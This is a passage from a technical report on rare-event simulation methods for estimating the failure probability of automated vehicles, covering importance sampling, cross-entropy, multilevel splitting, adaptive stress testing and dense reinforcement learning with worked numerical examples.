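### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from another distribution $q$ that produces failures more often, and gives each run the weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, called the likelihood ratio. A failure that $q$ makes a thousand times as common as traffic does then counts as a thousandth of a failure. The correction is exact on average, because

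$$P = \int \mathbf{1}[f(x)<\delta]\,p(x)\,dx = \int \mathbf{1}[f(x)<\delta]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx ,$$

and the last integral is the average of the weighted failures under $q$. The only condition is that $q$ must give some probability to every failure that can occur in traffic.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, described cut-ins by the reciprocal of the time to collision (TTC), which puts the rare dangerous cases in the tail of the distribution, and fitted an exponential distribution to this reciprocal. Suppose the reciprocal, $x$, is a cut-in's only parameter and has a mean of 0.1 per second, and the system fails whenever $x$ exceeds 1, meaning a TTC below 1 second. Then $P = e^{-10}$, or 0.0000454, and plain Monte Carlo needs 2.1 million runs for a precision of 20 per cent.

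Now draw $x$ from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 instead. The weight is $10e^{-10x}/e^{-x} = 10e^{-9x}$. Five draws, spread evenly over the new distribution, give these results:

| $x$ (per second) | TTC | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 9.1 s | pass | 0 |
| 0.36 | 2.8 s | pass | 0 |
| 0.69 | 1.4 s | pass | 0 |
| 1.20 | 0.83 s | failure | 0.000204 |
| 2.30 | 0.43 s | failure | 0.00000001 |

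The average of the last column is 0.0000408, which is 10 per cent too low. Five random draws would usually do much worse. The number of runs for a precision of 20 per cent is

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}[f<\delta]\,w^2\big]}{P^2}-1\right),$$

and the bracket on the right equals 13.3 here, against 22,000 for plain Monte Carlo. About 1,300 runs therefore replace 2.1 million.

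Producing even more failures does not help. With a mean of 10, nine draws in ten fail, but the bracket rises to 54 and the test needs four times as many runs. Most of the failures are now so extreme that traffic hardly ever produces them, so their weights are close to zero. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that a badly chosen $q$ can be worse than plain Monte Carlo. The ideal $q$ is the traffic distribution restricted to the failures. Every draw then fails and has weight $P$, so a single run gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing $P$, but practical methods try to approximate the sampler.

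### Many parameters, one product

With $d$ independent parameters, the weight of a run is a product of $d$ factors, $w = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_d$. Suppose that only the first parameter affects the outcome, and that the tester, not knowing this, shifts all of them. The factors of the other parameters are then independent of the result, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}[f<\delta]\,w^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}[f<\delta]\,w_1^2\big]\prod_{i=2}^{d}\mathbb{E}_q\big[w_i^2\big] .$$

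For a normally distributed parameter shifted by $s$ standard deviations, $\mathbb{E}_q[w_i^2] = e^{s^2}$. Shifting one irrelevant parameter by half a standard deviation multiplies the required runs by only 1.28, but shifting ten by that amount multiplies them by 12, and shifting fifty multiplies them by 270,000. Liu and Feng warn about this exponential growth.

Importance sampling can handle hundreds of parameters if the tester knows which few to change. A parameter that keeps its traffic distribution contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the importance weight, so it does not increase the weight's variance. Shifting those few in the direction that causes failures improves the estimate.

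### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns the sampler from the runs themselves.

1. Choose a family of distributions $q_\theta$ with adjustable settings $\theta$, such as exponential distributions with any mean. Start with the settings that match traffic.
2. Draw, say, 1,000 scenarios and simulate them. Use the score that the most dangerous 1 per cent reach as a temporary failure threshold. If more than 1 per cent fail by the real threshold, use that instead.
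3. Refit $\theta$ to the runs beyond the threshold, counting each with its weight $p/q_\theta$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new settings until the real threshold applies and the settings stop changing.
5. Fix the settings, draw new scenarios and compute the weighted estimate.

Step 3 selects the member of the family closest to the ideal sampler, which amounts to maximising $\mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathbf{1}[f<\delta]\ln q_\theta(x)\big]$. For an exponential distribution, the new mean is the weighted average of $x$ over the selected runs. In the cut-in example, the most dangerous 1 per cent of the first round have $x$ above 0.46 and average 0.56, so 0.56 becomes the new mean. In the second round, 17 per cent of the draws exceed 1, so the real threshold applies. The weighted average of the failures is 1.1, which gives a sampler as good as the one chosen by hand.

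The method suits systems with one main failure region and parameters whose distributions have simple formulas. If a system has two separate failure regions and the family of sampling distributions contains only single-peaked ones, the sampler settles on one region or somewhere between the two.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting expresses the small probability as a product of larger ones, without using a second distribution. The first factor is the chance of reaching a mildly dangerous level, the next is the chance of reaching a worse level from there, and so on.

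1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from traffic, simulate them and set the first level at the score that the most dangerous tenth reach.
2. Copy these 100 scenarios until there are 1,000 again, and propose a small random change to each copy. Reject a change that takes the scenario back below the level. Accept any other with probability $\min(1, p(x_{\text{new}})/p(x_{\text{old}}))$, which keeps the copies distributed as traffic would produce them beyond that level.
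3. Set the next level from the new scores and repeat until the real threshold is within reach.
4. Multiply the shares together.

In the cut-in example, the levels are about 0.23, 0.46, 0.69 and 0.92, and 45 per cent of the last group exceed 1. About 5,000 runs give an estimate of $0.1^4 \times 0.45 = 0.000045$. The relative error would be about 19 per cent if the copies were independent, but it is larger in practice because each copy resembles its parent. Plain Monte Carlo with 5,000 runs would produce no failures about four times out of five.

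Splitting uses no weights, so it avoids the product of weights that can explode, and it suits scenarios with many parameters or with distributions that are hard to shift. It needs a graded score that worsens as a scenario approaches failure. If scenarios that score as safe surround a failure region, the copies may never reach it. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked industry practitioners about research methods, recommends subset simulation, a form of splitting, for driving systems. The practitioners already used similar techniques and named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation.

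### From single lane changes to whole trips

Zhao and colleagues introduced these methods to driving by describing each lane change with three random variables: the speed of the car changing lanes, its distance from the following car, and the time to collision. They fitted the distributions to about 174,000 recorded lane changes in which the following car was closing in. They tested a model of adaptive cruise control with emergency braking based on a 2011 Volvo. To estimate how often the two cars came too close, with a precision of 20 per cent at 80 per cent confidence, they needed 364 runs with importance sampling, compared with about 5,900 with plain Monte Carlo.

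The published speed-up is far larger, at 2,000 to 20,000 times, because it is measured in miles. Drivers in the recordings met such a lane change once every 7.6 miles, while a simulated one covered about 70 metres. Of the factor of 2,770 for close encounters, about 170 comes from leaving out the miles in between, which plain Monte Carlo simulation also does. Importance sampling contributes a factor of 16, but this excludes the ten rounds of 100 runs used to find the sampler. Including them reduces the factor to about 4. The gain is bigger for rarer events. If the crash runs were about as long as the others, importance sampling cut the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate about seventyfold.

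In 2018, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues increased the number of parameters to about 500 in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated six cars driving along 2 km of a Californian motorway. The parameters were the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, plus 404 weights of a neural network that drove the five surrounding cars and set their driving style. To keep the likelihood ratios stable, they let the search shift the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01. In the scenarios generated by the learned sampler, the surrounding cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and those behind it drove 20 per cent faster. The sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo.

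It is less clear whether the learned sampler saved any computing. For a driving system based on lidar, a laser scanner, 100,000 runs with the sampler gave an estimated probability of 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9, but learning the sampler had taken another 500,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5. For a second system, which used camera images and ran 15 times slower, O'Kelly and colleagues reused the tuned method and spent only 20,000 runs on learning. In that case, the sampler did save computing for the rarest events.

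Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, avoided learning a new sampler for every vehicle. They replaced the tested vehicle with a surrogate, a driving model calibrated on human drivers, and gave every scenario a criticality,

$$V(x) = P(\text{surrogate fails} \mid x)\; p(x) .$$

The library consists of scenarios with $V$ above a threshold. An optimiser run from several starting points finds some of them, and a flood fill then collects their neighbours. Most tests use scenarios sampled from the library in proportion to $V$, while a small share $\varepsilon$ use scenarios sampled uniformly from outside it. If the tested vehicle's failure probabilities were proportional to the surrogate's everywhere, and no failure lay outside the library, sampling from the library alone would give an estimate with no error. The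 estimate is unbiased for any vehicle when $\varepsilon$ is above zero.

An unbiased estimator is right on average over many repeated tests, but the estimate from a single test can be far off. Suppose there are 10,000 scenarios, 100 of them in the library, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. One scenario outside the library makes up a thousandth of real traffic, and the tested vehicle always fails in it although the surrogate never does. Failures inside the library have a total probability of 0.0001, so the true failure probability is 0.0011. In a test of 1,000 runs, the chance of drawing the missing scenario is 1 per cent. Therefore, 99 per cent of such tests give an estimate of about 0.0001, and the other 1 per cent give about 0.1.

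Later methods adapt to the vehicle being tested. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) adjusts the weighted results after the test by subtracting a function that fluctuates with them and has a known average. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) applies this correction to a mixture of several samplers in overtaking tests, and shows that the variance falls to zero if any one of the samplers is ideal.

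Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, extend importance sampling to whole trips through a town. The weight is a product over every action of every surrounding car, which would normally make the method unworkable. But the sampler changes behaviour only at critical moments, and then only for the car with the highest criticality, so all other factors are exactly 1. Its companion, *Part II* (2026), tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps and estimated 0.003 crashes per mile, a thousand times the human rate. With a crash every 330 miles, plain Monte Carlo would have needed about 32,000 simulated miles to reach a precision of 20 per cent. For a system as safe as a human it would need 32 million, and this test does not show how well the weights behave at that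 crash rate.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) studied a safer system, the planner of a commercial self-driving truck, and found failures where plain Monte Carlo found none. It then looked for common patterns in the sensor noise behind them. The failures it found are good evidence that such samplers work for falsification on a real product, but not that they can measure its failure probability.

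### Confident underestimates

Suppose that a car leaves its lane when a gust is at least 4 standard deviations from the mean to the right, or at least 3 to the left. If gusts are normally distributed, right-hand failures have a probability of 0.0000317 and left-hand failures 0.00135. A tester who knows only about the right-hand failures centres the sampler on 4. In 10,000 runs, the chance of sampling even one gust beyond 3 to the left is about one in a hundred million. The tester will therefore estimate a failure probability of about 0.0000317, with an estimated relative error of 2 per cent, when the true probability is 44 times as high.

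When a sampler misses a region of failures, more runs still make the reported error smaller, because the tester computes it from the scatter of the results and none of them come from that region. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove that this can happen to any importance sampler that omits a dominating point, the most probable failure in its part of the failure set. Their two-parameter example had two such points. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution underestimated the failure probability by about 50 per cent, yet for most settings the reported error was below 5 per cent. Multilevel splitting underestimated the probability by 30 to 40 per cent. The cross-entropy method was accurate with two normal distributions, but the testers knew that there were two points to cover.

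In the motorway study by O'Kelly and colleagues, the cross-entropy sampler may have neglected some kind of crash, which would make its estimates too low. For the camera-based system, its estimates are below the plain Monte Carlo estimates at all four thresholds listed. At one threshold, the cross-entropy estimate is 190 in a million and the Monte Carlo estimate is 432 in a million, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. The thresholds share the same runs, so the four comparisons count as one piece of evidence, and the pattern could be due to chance.

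A simple precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from ordinary traffic. This caps every weight at 10, whereas the sampler centred on 4 gives a gust of 3 to the left a weight of 485 million. In the gust example, 1,000 of the 10,000 runs would follow ordinary traffic, with a 74 per cent chance that at least one hits the missing region. The precaution does little for a region with a probability of one in 100,000, which 1,000 ordinary runs would hit in about one test in a hundred. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a stated accuracy and confidence for a finite number of runs, based on inequalities for weighted averages. Such inequalities need a limit on the weights or their variance, which the cap provides and the largest weight seen so far does not.

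### An upper bound from safe runs

Arief and colleagues compute an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the exact probability, and the bound stays valid even if the search overlooks a failure region. Their method assumes orthogonal monotonicity: if a scenario fails, then every scenario that is at least as extreme in all parameters fails too. Suppose the parameters are how hard the car ahead brakes and how slippery the road is. If the system survives braking of strength 3 on a road of slipperiness 2, it must also survive every scenario where neither value is higher, since a failure there would imply one at the tested point. Each safe run therefore rules out failures in a whole rectangle of scenarios.

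1. Simulate a first batch of scenarios, drawn with any sampler, and label each as safe or failed.
2. Train a small neural network to predict which scenarios fail.
3. Lower the network's failure threshold until everything it still classes as safe lies inside the cleared rectangles. The remainder is an outer approximation, which contains all failures and some safe scenarios.
4. Find the dominating points of the outer approximation, place a normal distribution on each, and use the mixture to estimate the probability of the whole approximation.

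Step 4 needs no further simulation because the network determines which draws count. Arief and colleagues applied the method to one car following another for a minute, with 15 random accelerations for the lead car. Plain Monte Carlo found no crashes in 10,000 runs. Their bounds were consistent with the other estimates. The network needed only 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 when the rectangles were used directly.

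Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, used a driving test in which one car cuts in while another follows closely. The motion of the two cars over 15 time steps is described by 120 random quantities. The crash probability was about 2 in 100,000.

| Method | Runs for 20% relative error | Estimate divided by the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 431,210 | 1 |
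| Importance sampling without the bound | 178,832 | 1.01 |
| Upper bound | 32,044 | 5.33 |
| Upper bound, refined in several batches | 40,231 | 2.49 |

The first figure looks low, as that many runs would produce only about nine crashes, so the methods below it may save more runs than the table suggests. The upper bound was 14 times too high for a traffic-sign classifier with noise on every pixel of the image. The bound loosens quickly as parameters are added, because the first batch covers less of the boundary. A developer whose target is ten times higher can still use a bound that is five times too high, but cannot use it to rank two systems of similar safety.

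Monotonicity is harder to justify. It is plausible for a car that only follows and brakes, but it fails when a pedestrian is hit only if they step out at one particular moment, and would be safe stepping out earlier or later. It also fails when the driving system changes tactics. In the car-following example at the start of the report, a shorter gap can be safe because the system brakes there instead of steering. One safe run would then mark as safe a rectangle that contains crashes, and the bound would no longer hold. Arief and colleagues offer no guarantee for such systems and suggest transforming the parameters to restore monotonicity. The search for dominating points also assumes normal distributions, or others with thin tails.

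### The traffic model

All of these methods take the traffic distribution $p$ as given, so errors in $p$ carry over to the estimated failure probability. If the mean of $x$ in the cut-in example is 0.11 instead of 0.1, the failure probability rises 2.5 times. The shape of the tail matters even more. Zhao and colleagues found that a heavier-tailed Pareto distribution fitted their data almost as well as the exponential distribution, which they chose for simplicity. A Pareto distribution with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.1 gives a failure probability of 0.00057, more than 12 times as high. The 2,992 cut-ins in the highD recordings would contain on average 0.1 failure cases under the exponential distribution and 1.7 under the Pareto, too few to choose between them.

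Recordings of people driving among other people also show little about how people behave around an automated car, as O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. They correctly argue that their search can still find dangerous scenarios when the model is inaccurate, but the probabilities attached to those scenarios are then wrong.

Liu and colleagues calibrate the rare behaviour directly. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking a neighbouring car for a while, and they adjust the chances of such errors until the simulated crashes match accident statistics. Their simulated traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the records. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was calibrated to crash statistics. The calibration sets how often simulated drivers crash with each other, but it doesn't show whether their errors are realistic when encountered by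 a car that reacts differently from a human.

A tester who stores every scenario with its result can update the failure probability estimate for a better traffic model without another simulation, by recomputing the weights with the new $p$. This works as long as the old sampler visited the scenarios that the new model makes likely.

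## Adversaries that act throughout the scenario

Most of the searches described so far fix the other road users' behaviour before the run starts. Suppose instead that two nearby vehicles each choose one of five actions at every time step: change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Together they have 25 combinations per step, so a scenario of 50 steps has $25^{50}$ possible sequences, or about $8 \times 10^{69}$. A genetic algorithm could treat each sequence as a list of 100 choices, but it gets only one score per list, which doesn't show which choices caused the danger.

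The alternative is to search for a policy, a rule that maps the current traffic situation to the next action. The policy is usually a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The program runs the simulation, computes a reward from what happened, and adjusts the network to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as the usual choice when the search covers timed sequences or policies, and adds that such searches are not guaranteed to find the most critical scenarios.

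A policy can have far more numbers to set than a sequence. A network with three layers of 256 neurons has more than 130,000 weights, against 100 choices in the example. Liu and Feng describe the switch from a sequence to a policy as moving the problem from the space of driving variables to the space of network weights. The switch helps because every step uses the same weights, so what the policy learns about braking 30 m ahead of the ego vehicle at step 12 also applies at step 40. In a deterministic simulator with one fixed start, the best policy is no more dangerous than the best fixed sequence, but it can be quicker to find and can respond when the start or the tested system changes.

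### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain why likelihood matters: an oncoming car can almost always swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment, so a search for any crash will find one that nobody could have avoided. They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and set it up as a sequence of decisions with three parts:

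- The state is everything that determines how the simulation continues, including positions, speeds and the internal memory of the system under test.
- The disturbances are the random quantities that the adversary controls at each step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or a sensor error. A probability model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ gives the likelihood of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$.
- The reward is a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure and $-d$ if it ends without one, where $d$ is how far the run was from failing. Every earlier step earns $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$.

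The sum of the log probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so the most likely failure has the highest total. The bonus has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than any near miss.

Suppose a pedestrian can reach the car's path by one sharp swerve of 4 standard deviations or by eight gentle ones of 1 standard deviation each. If accelerations are normally distributed, a step $z$ standard deviations from the mean lowers the log-likelihood by $z^2/2$. The sharp swerve lowers it by 8 and the gentle ones by 4 in total, so the gentle path is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely.

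*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to cars with a different penalty, $\log(1+M)$ per step. $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The sharp swerve now has a penalty of $\log 5 = 1.6$ and the eight gentle ones have a total penalty of $8 \log 2 = 5.5$, so the ranking reverses. A search with this penalty finds collisions that need few unusual steps, which are not always the most likely collisions.

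### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues solve the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

1. Start at the beginning of the scenario and follow the tree of disturbances tried so far. At each node, take the disturbance with the highest $Q + c\sqrt{\ln N / n}$, the same kind of rating that LaMCTS gives its regions. Here $Q$ is the average reward that followed the disturbance, $N$ counts visits to the node, $n$ counts earlier tries of the disturbance there, and $c$ is the exploration constant.
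2. Add a new disturbance at a node only while the number already tried there is below $kN^{\alpha}$, where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Without this limit, a search over continuous values would never try any disturbance twice.
3. On reaching a situation that is not in the tree, add it and finish the run with random disturbances.
4. Add up the rewards, update the averages along the path, and store the run if it is the best so far.

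Many simulators do not expose their internal state, so Lee and colleagues let the search choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the list of seeds can stand in for the state. But each seed sets all the disturbances at once, so the search cannot keep a useful pedestrian movement while discarding the sensor errors that came with it.

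Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning on a scenario in which a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The adversary set two accelerations and four sensor errors per pedestrian at each of up to 100 steps, so a scenario had up to 600 variables with one pedestrian and 1,200 with two. The reinforcement learning network received the relative positions and speeds and produced the mean of a normal distribution, from which the program drew the accelerations and sensor errors.

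| Pedestrians | Steps for one tree search, average | Steps for reinforcement learning | Best reward, tree search | Best reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane centre | 4.9 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane centre | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues report that reinforcement learning needed less than 1 per cent of the simulator steps that tree search did. They multiplied the average for one tree search by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result, and even then the figure does not hold for the second scenario. Compared with a single tree search, reinforcement learning took 43 times as many steps in the second scenario, and a sixth and a sixteenth as many in the other two. Its better rewards are stronger evidence in its favour, since it found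 a collision with smaller disturbances in all three scenarios.

The second scenario also exposed a real fault in the driving model, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. As a result, the pedestrian hardly had to deviate from normal walking.

### The same attack twenty-five times

The reward in adaptive stress testing has a single optimum and does not encourage the search to find different kinds of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, showed this with two cars approaching a crosswalk and a pedestrian waiting on each side. A run failed if the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or of the car behind. Tree search returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian moved too close to a lead car that had already stopped.

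They then changed the reward for a failure to the average distance between its trajectories and those of the failures already found. To compare two trajectories, the program cuts each into the same number of pieces, finds the centre of each piece and averages the distances between matching centres. If three pairs of centres are 1, 2 and 3 m apart, the distance between the trajectories is 2 m.

| Kind of failure | Original reward | Reward for different trajectories |
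|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches the stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

With the same number of iterations, the search using the new reward found both failures that an engineer could fix, although three fifths of its results were still unavoidable failures. One experiment with 25 results is weak evidence of how well this works elsewhere. Different trajectories can also lead to the same kind of crash, the weakness Javanmardi and colleagues found when they measured diversity by scenario parameters.

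### Dense reinforcement learning

In the crosswalk tests, a collision was never more than 100 steps away, but on a motorway almost every step is uneventful, which leads to the curse of rarity. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) addresses this by training only on critical steps, as Liu and Feng recommend for rare events.

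A step is uncritical if nothing the surrounding cars could do at that moment would change the expected outcome. Formally, $v_\pi(s) = q_\pi(s,a)$ for every action $a$, where $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward in state $s$ and $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking $a$ there. Checking this exactly would require already knowing these expected rewards, so Feng and colleagues instead use a criticality measure, a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second. The program drops the uncritical steps and joins the rest together.

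In one generated crash, a car cut in and forced the ego vehicle to brake. A second car changed lanes 2.8 seconds later and caused the collision. The program removed the 28 non-critical steps in between, so the reward for the crash passed directly from the lane change back to the cut-in.

In the first experiment, the network controlled the eight nearest cars over 400 m of a three-lane motorway. Every 0.1 seconds, each car could change lane in either direction or choose one of 31 accelerations, giving $33^8$, or about 1.4 trillion, joint actions per step. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Dense training discarded 80.5 per cent of the runs entirely and 99.3 per cent of all steps. It learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning, which differed only in using all the data, failed to learn.

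The second experiment estimated how often the driving system crashes, which calls for a more restrained adversary. All cars follow recorded human behaviour except the most dangerous one, and the network sets only the probability that this car makes its most dangerous manoeuvre. The importance weights from rare-event sampling then correct the crash count. The reward for run $x$ is

$$r(x) = -\mathbf{1}[\text{crash}]\; W_\pi(x)\, W_b(x),$$

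where $W_\pi$ is the run's weight under the network's policy and $W_b$ its weight under the policy that generated the training data. Maximising this reward minimises the variance of the crash estimate.

The training data must not come from the network's own policy. When Feng and colleagues tried that, crashes became more frequent during training but the final estimate was too low. A network that never makes a certain manoeuvre never learns that the manoeuvre causes crashes, and it can raise its reward by avoiding the crashes that have large weights. Feng and colleagues therefore generated the data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1 per cent.

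| Test | Runs with plain Monte Carlo | Runs with dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated motorway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

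All the run counts are for a precision of 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. On the 400 m motorway, the trained traffic caused a crash in 3.2 runs per thousand, about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic. The reduction in runs was only a tenth of that factor because the crashes had very different weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 runs would have been enough.

The speed-ups cover test runs but not training, which used a cluster with 500 processor cores. To check the estimate, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain simulations. At the crash rate they measured, these would produce about 37 crashes, enough to confirm the overall rate to within roughly 27 per cent but too few to draw many conclusions about the rarer types of crash.

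The track results are the most striking but the hardest to compare with the others. A retrofitted Lincoln running Autoware, the open-source driving system, drove on an empty track and reacted to simulated cars. Realistic traffic would still have required around 10,000 laps, so the team replaced it with simplified driver models. The 1,000- to 2,000-fold speed-up in simulation is a better guide to how much testing the method saves. The Lincoln received the other cars' positions by radio, so the test covered planning and control but not perception.

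### When the tested system changes

An adversary trained against one driving system may learn weaknesses that the next software version no longer has. Feng and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it measures danger using a general model of driving. When they tested a second driving model without retraining the traffic, the method still produced an accurate estimate, about 1,000 times faster than plain sampling.

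However, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that a reused test environment can underestimate the crash rate if it was built on a single surrogate, for the same reason that a scenario library does when it leaves out some of the tested car's failures. To correct this, they combine several surrogates and adjust the mixture as results come in.

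Suppose three surrogates give crash probabilities of 0, 0 and 3 per cent for a manoeuvre. An equal mixture gives 1 per cent, so the adversary will sometimes try it. If the tested car crashes about 3 per cent of the time, the program gives more weight to the third surrogate. The program concentrates its learning on manoeuvres where the mixture and the tested car differ most. In simulated overtaking, this method was more efficient than plain sampling or an environment built on one surrogate. A failure that none of the surrogates share would still appear in testing only about as often as in traffic.

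*TeraSim* (2025), a later traffic simulator, also makes dangerous behaviour more frequent at critical moments. *TeraSim* reports that the failures it uncovers are specific to each tested vehicle. A new software version therefore needs new tests even when the adversary does not need retraining.

Adaptive stress testing needs a new search for each version because it optimises against one particular system. The crosswalk experiment took 800,000 steps. At 100 steps and 12 seconds a run, that is 8,000 runs and about 27 hours. Lee and colleagues' differential adaptive stress testing runs the old and new versions in parallel simulators and rewards the adversary when only the new version fails. This directs the search toward faults that the update introduced rather than known ones.

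### Searching the starting conditions as well

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, note that the early solver also had to start afresh for every initial condition, without using what it had learned from similar ones. At 27 hours a search, 100 starting positions would take almost four months. Their revised solver does not have to start again each time.

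One town in the CARLA simulator has 372 places where a car can start. Liang and colleagues calculate that a scenario with five surrounding vehicles has about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ starting arrangements, without counting the ways the vehicles could then move.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned adversary with a search over starting conditions. The ego vehicle and one adversary drive on a two-lane road in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator. At each of up to 40 steps, the adversary chooses among the same five actions as in the opening example. Reinforcement learning uses 3,000 of the 4,000 available tests. The adversary receives a small reward for coming closer than a safe distance and 30 points for a valid crash, defined as one where it left the ego vehicle enough room to react.

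A genetic algorithm uses the remaining 1,000 tests to search over 11 parameters. Ten describe the position, lane, heading, speed and target lane of the two cars, and the last selects one of the crashes recorded during training. The adversary replays its actions from that crash from the new starting state, while the ego vehicle reacts to the new situation.

The full method found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than the learned adversary alone, though one passage gives the gain as 78 per cent for the second of the two systems tested. The learned adversary alone outperformed random actions, a genetic search over fixed action sequences, and an earlier reinforcement-learning adversary that was rewarded for every crash, valid or not. After removing near-duplicates, Humeniuk and colleagues had about 200 failures per system, which they grouped into about 12 patterns.

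Part of the gain comes from a larger search space. During training, both cars always started at 25 m/s with the adversary 32 to 80 m ahead, so the learned adversary could not find failures that begin at other speeds. Replacing the genetic algorithm with random starts produced fewer failures, but the number of patterns did not differ significantly. Varying the starts seems to produce the variety of patterns, while the genetic algorithm mostly adds more examples.

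On the first system, training the adversary and searching the starts at the same time did slightly worse than doing them in two stages. On the second, it did no better than the adversary alone.

The tested systems were small neural networks trained for 8,000 steps, and some of their failures were plain rear-end collisions with a car that slowed down ahead. The results are therefore useful for comparing search methods but a poor guide to how many failures Dynasto would find in a mature driving system.

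### Describing behaviour with fewer numbers

Testers can also describe a whole manoeuvre with a few parameters instead of choosing an action at every step. *Realistic Safety-critical Scenarios Search for Autonomous Driving System via Behavior Tree* (Zhang, Ming and colleagues, 2023) describes each road user by a behaviour tree, a structure of named behaviours and the conditions that trigger them. In one example, a car ahead of the ego vehicle comes upon road works, changes lane and then cruises. Four numbers describe the manoeuvre: the car's lead over the ego vehicle, its distance from the road works when it starts to change lane, the duration of the lane change, and its final speed.

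Their program also converts recorded trajectories into behaviour trees and takes the parameter ranges from real traffic. It found more types of critical scenario than the methods they compared it with, while generating only about 30 per cent as many scenarios. But road users can do only what the available behaviours allow, so simulating a driver who starts to change lane, hesitates and swerves back would require a new behaviour.

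A model trained on recorded traffic can shorten the scenario's description without anyone listing behaviours by hand. Some of these models turn a short list of random numbers, called a latent code, into trajectories for all the road users at once. The tester decodes a code, simulates the trajectories, scores the run and uses the score to choose the next code. If 20 cars each choose a speed change and a steering change at 50 steps, the scenario has 2,000 numbers. A latent code might have 32, which is few enough for Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary search.

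Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a realistic sequence in many small steps, can also generate disturbances. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, the 2025 intersection study, used one to generate sequences of sensor errors that lead to a collision. Sampling from such a model takes little compute, but the model must be trained on failures that a slower method has already found.

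A model trained on ordinary traffic generates trajectories that look realistic because they resemble the recordings, but the recordings contain few emergencies. A search for crashes therefore pushes the model towards codes unlike its training data, where its trajectories are least trustworthy.

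## Whether a found failure is a real hazard

A search returns every scenario whose score passed the threshold, but not every such scenario is a hazard on the road. A failure can mislead in four ways:

- The situation may be physically impossible. If an engineer adds icy roads to the cut-in, the other car may change lanes in 2 seconds on a surface where its tyres have too little grip to do so.
- No driver could have avoided the crash. A car at 15 m/s that appears 5 m in front of an ego vehicle at 36 m/s leaves a quarter of a second to react.
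- Another road user may have caused it, for example by running into the back of an ego vehicle that braked gently.
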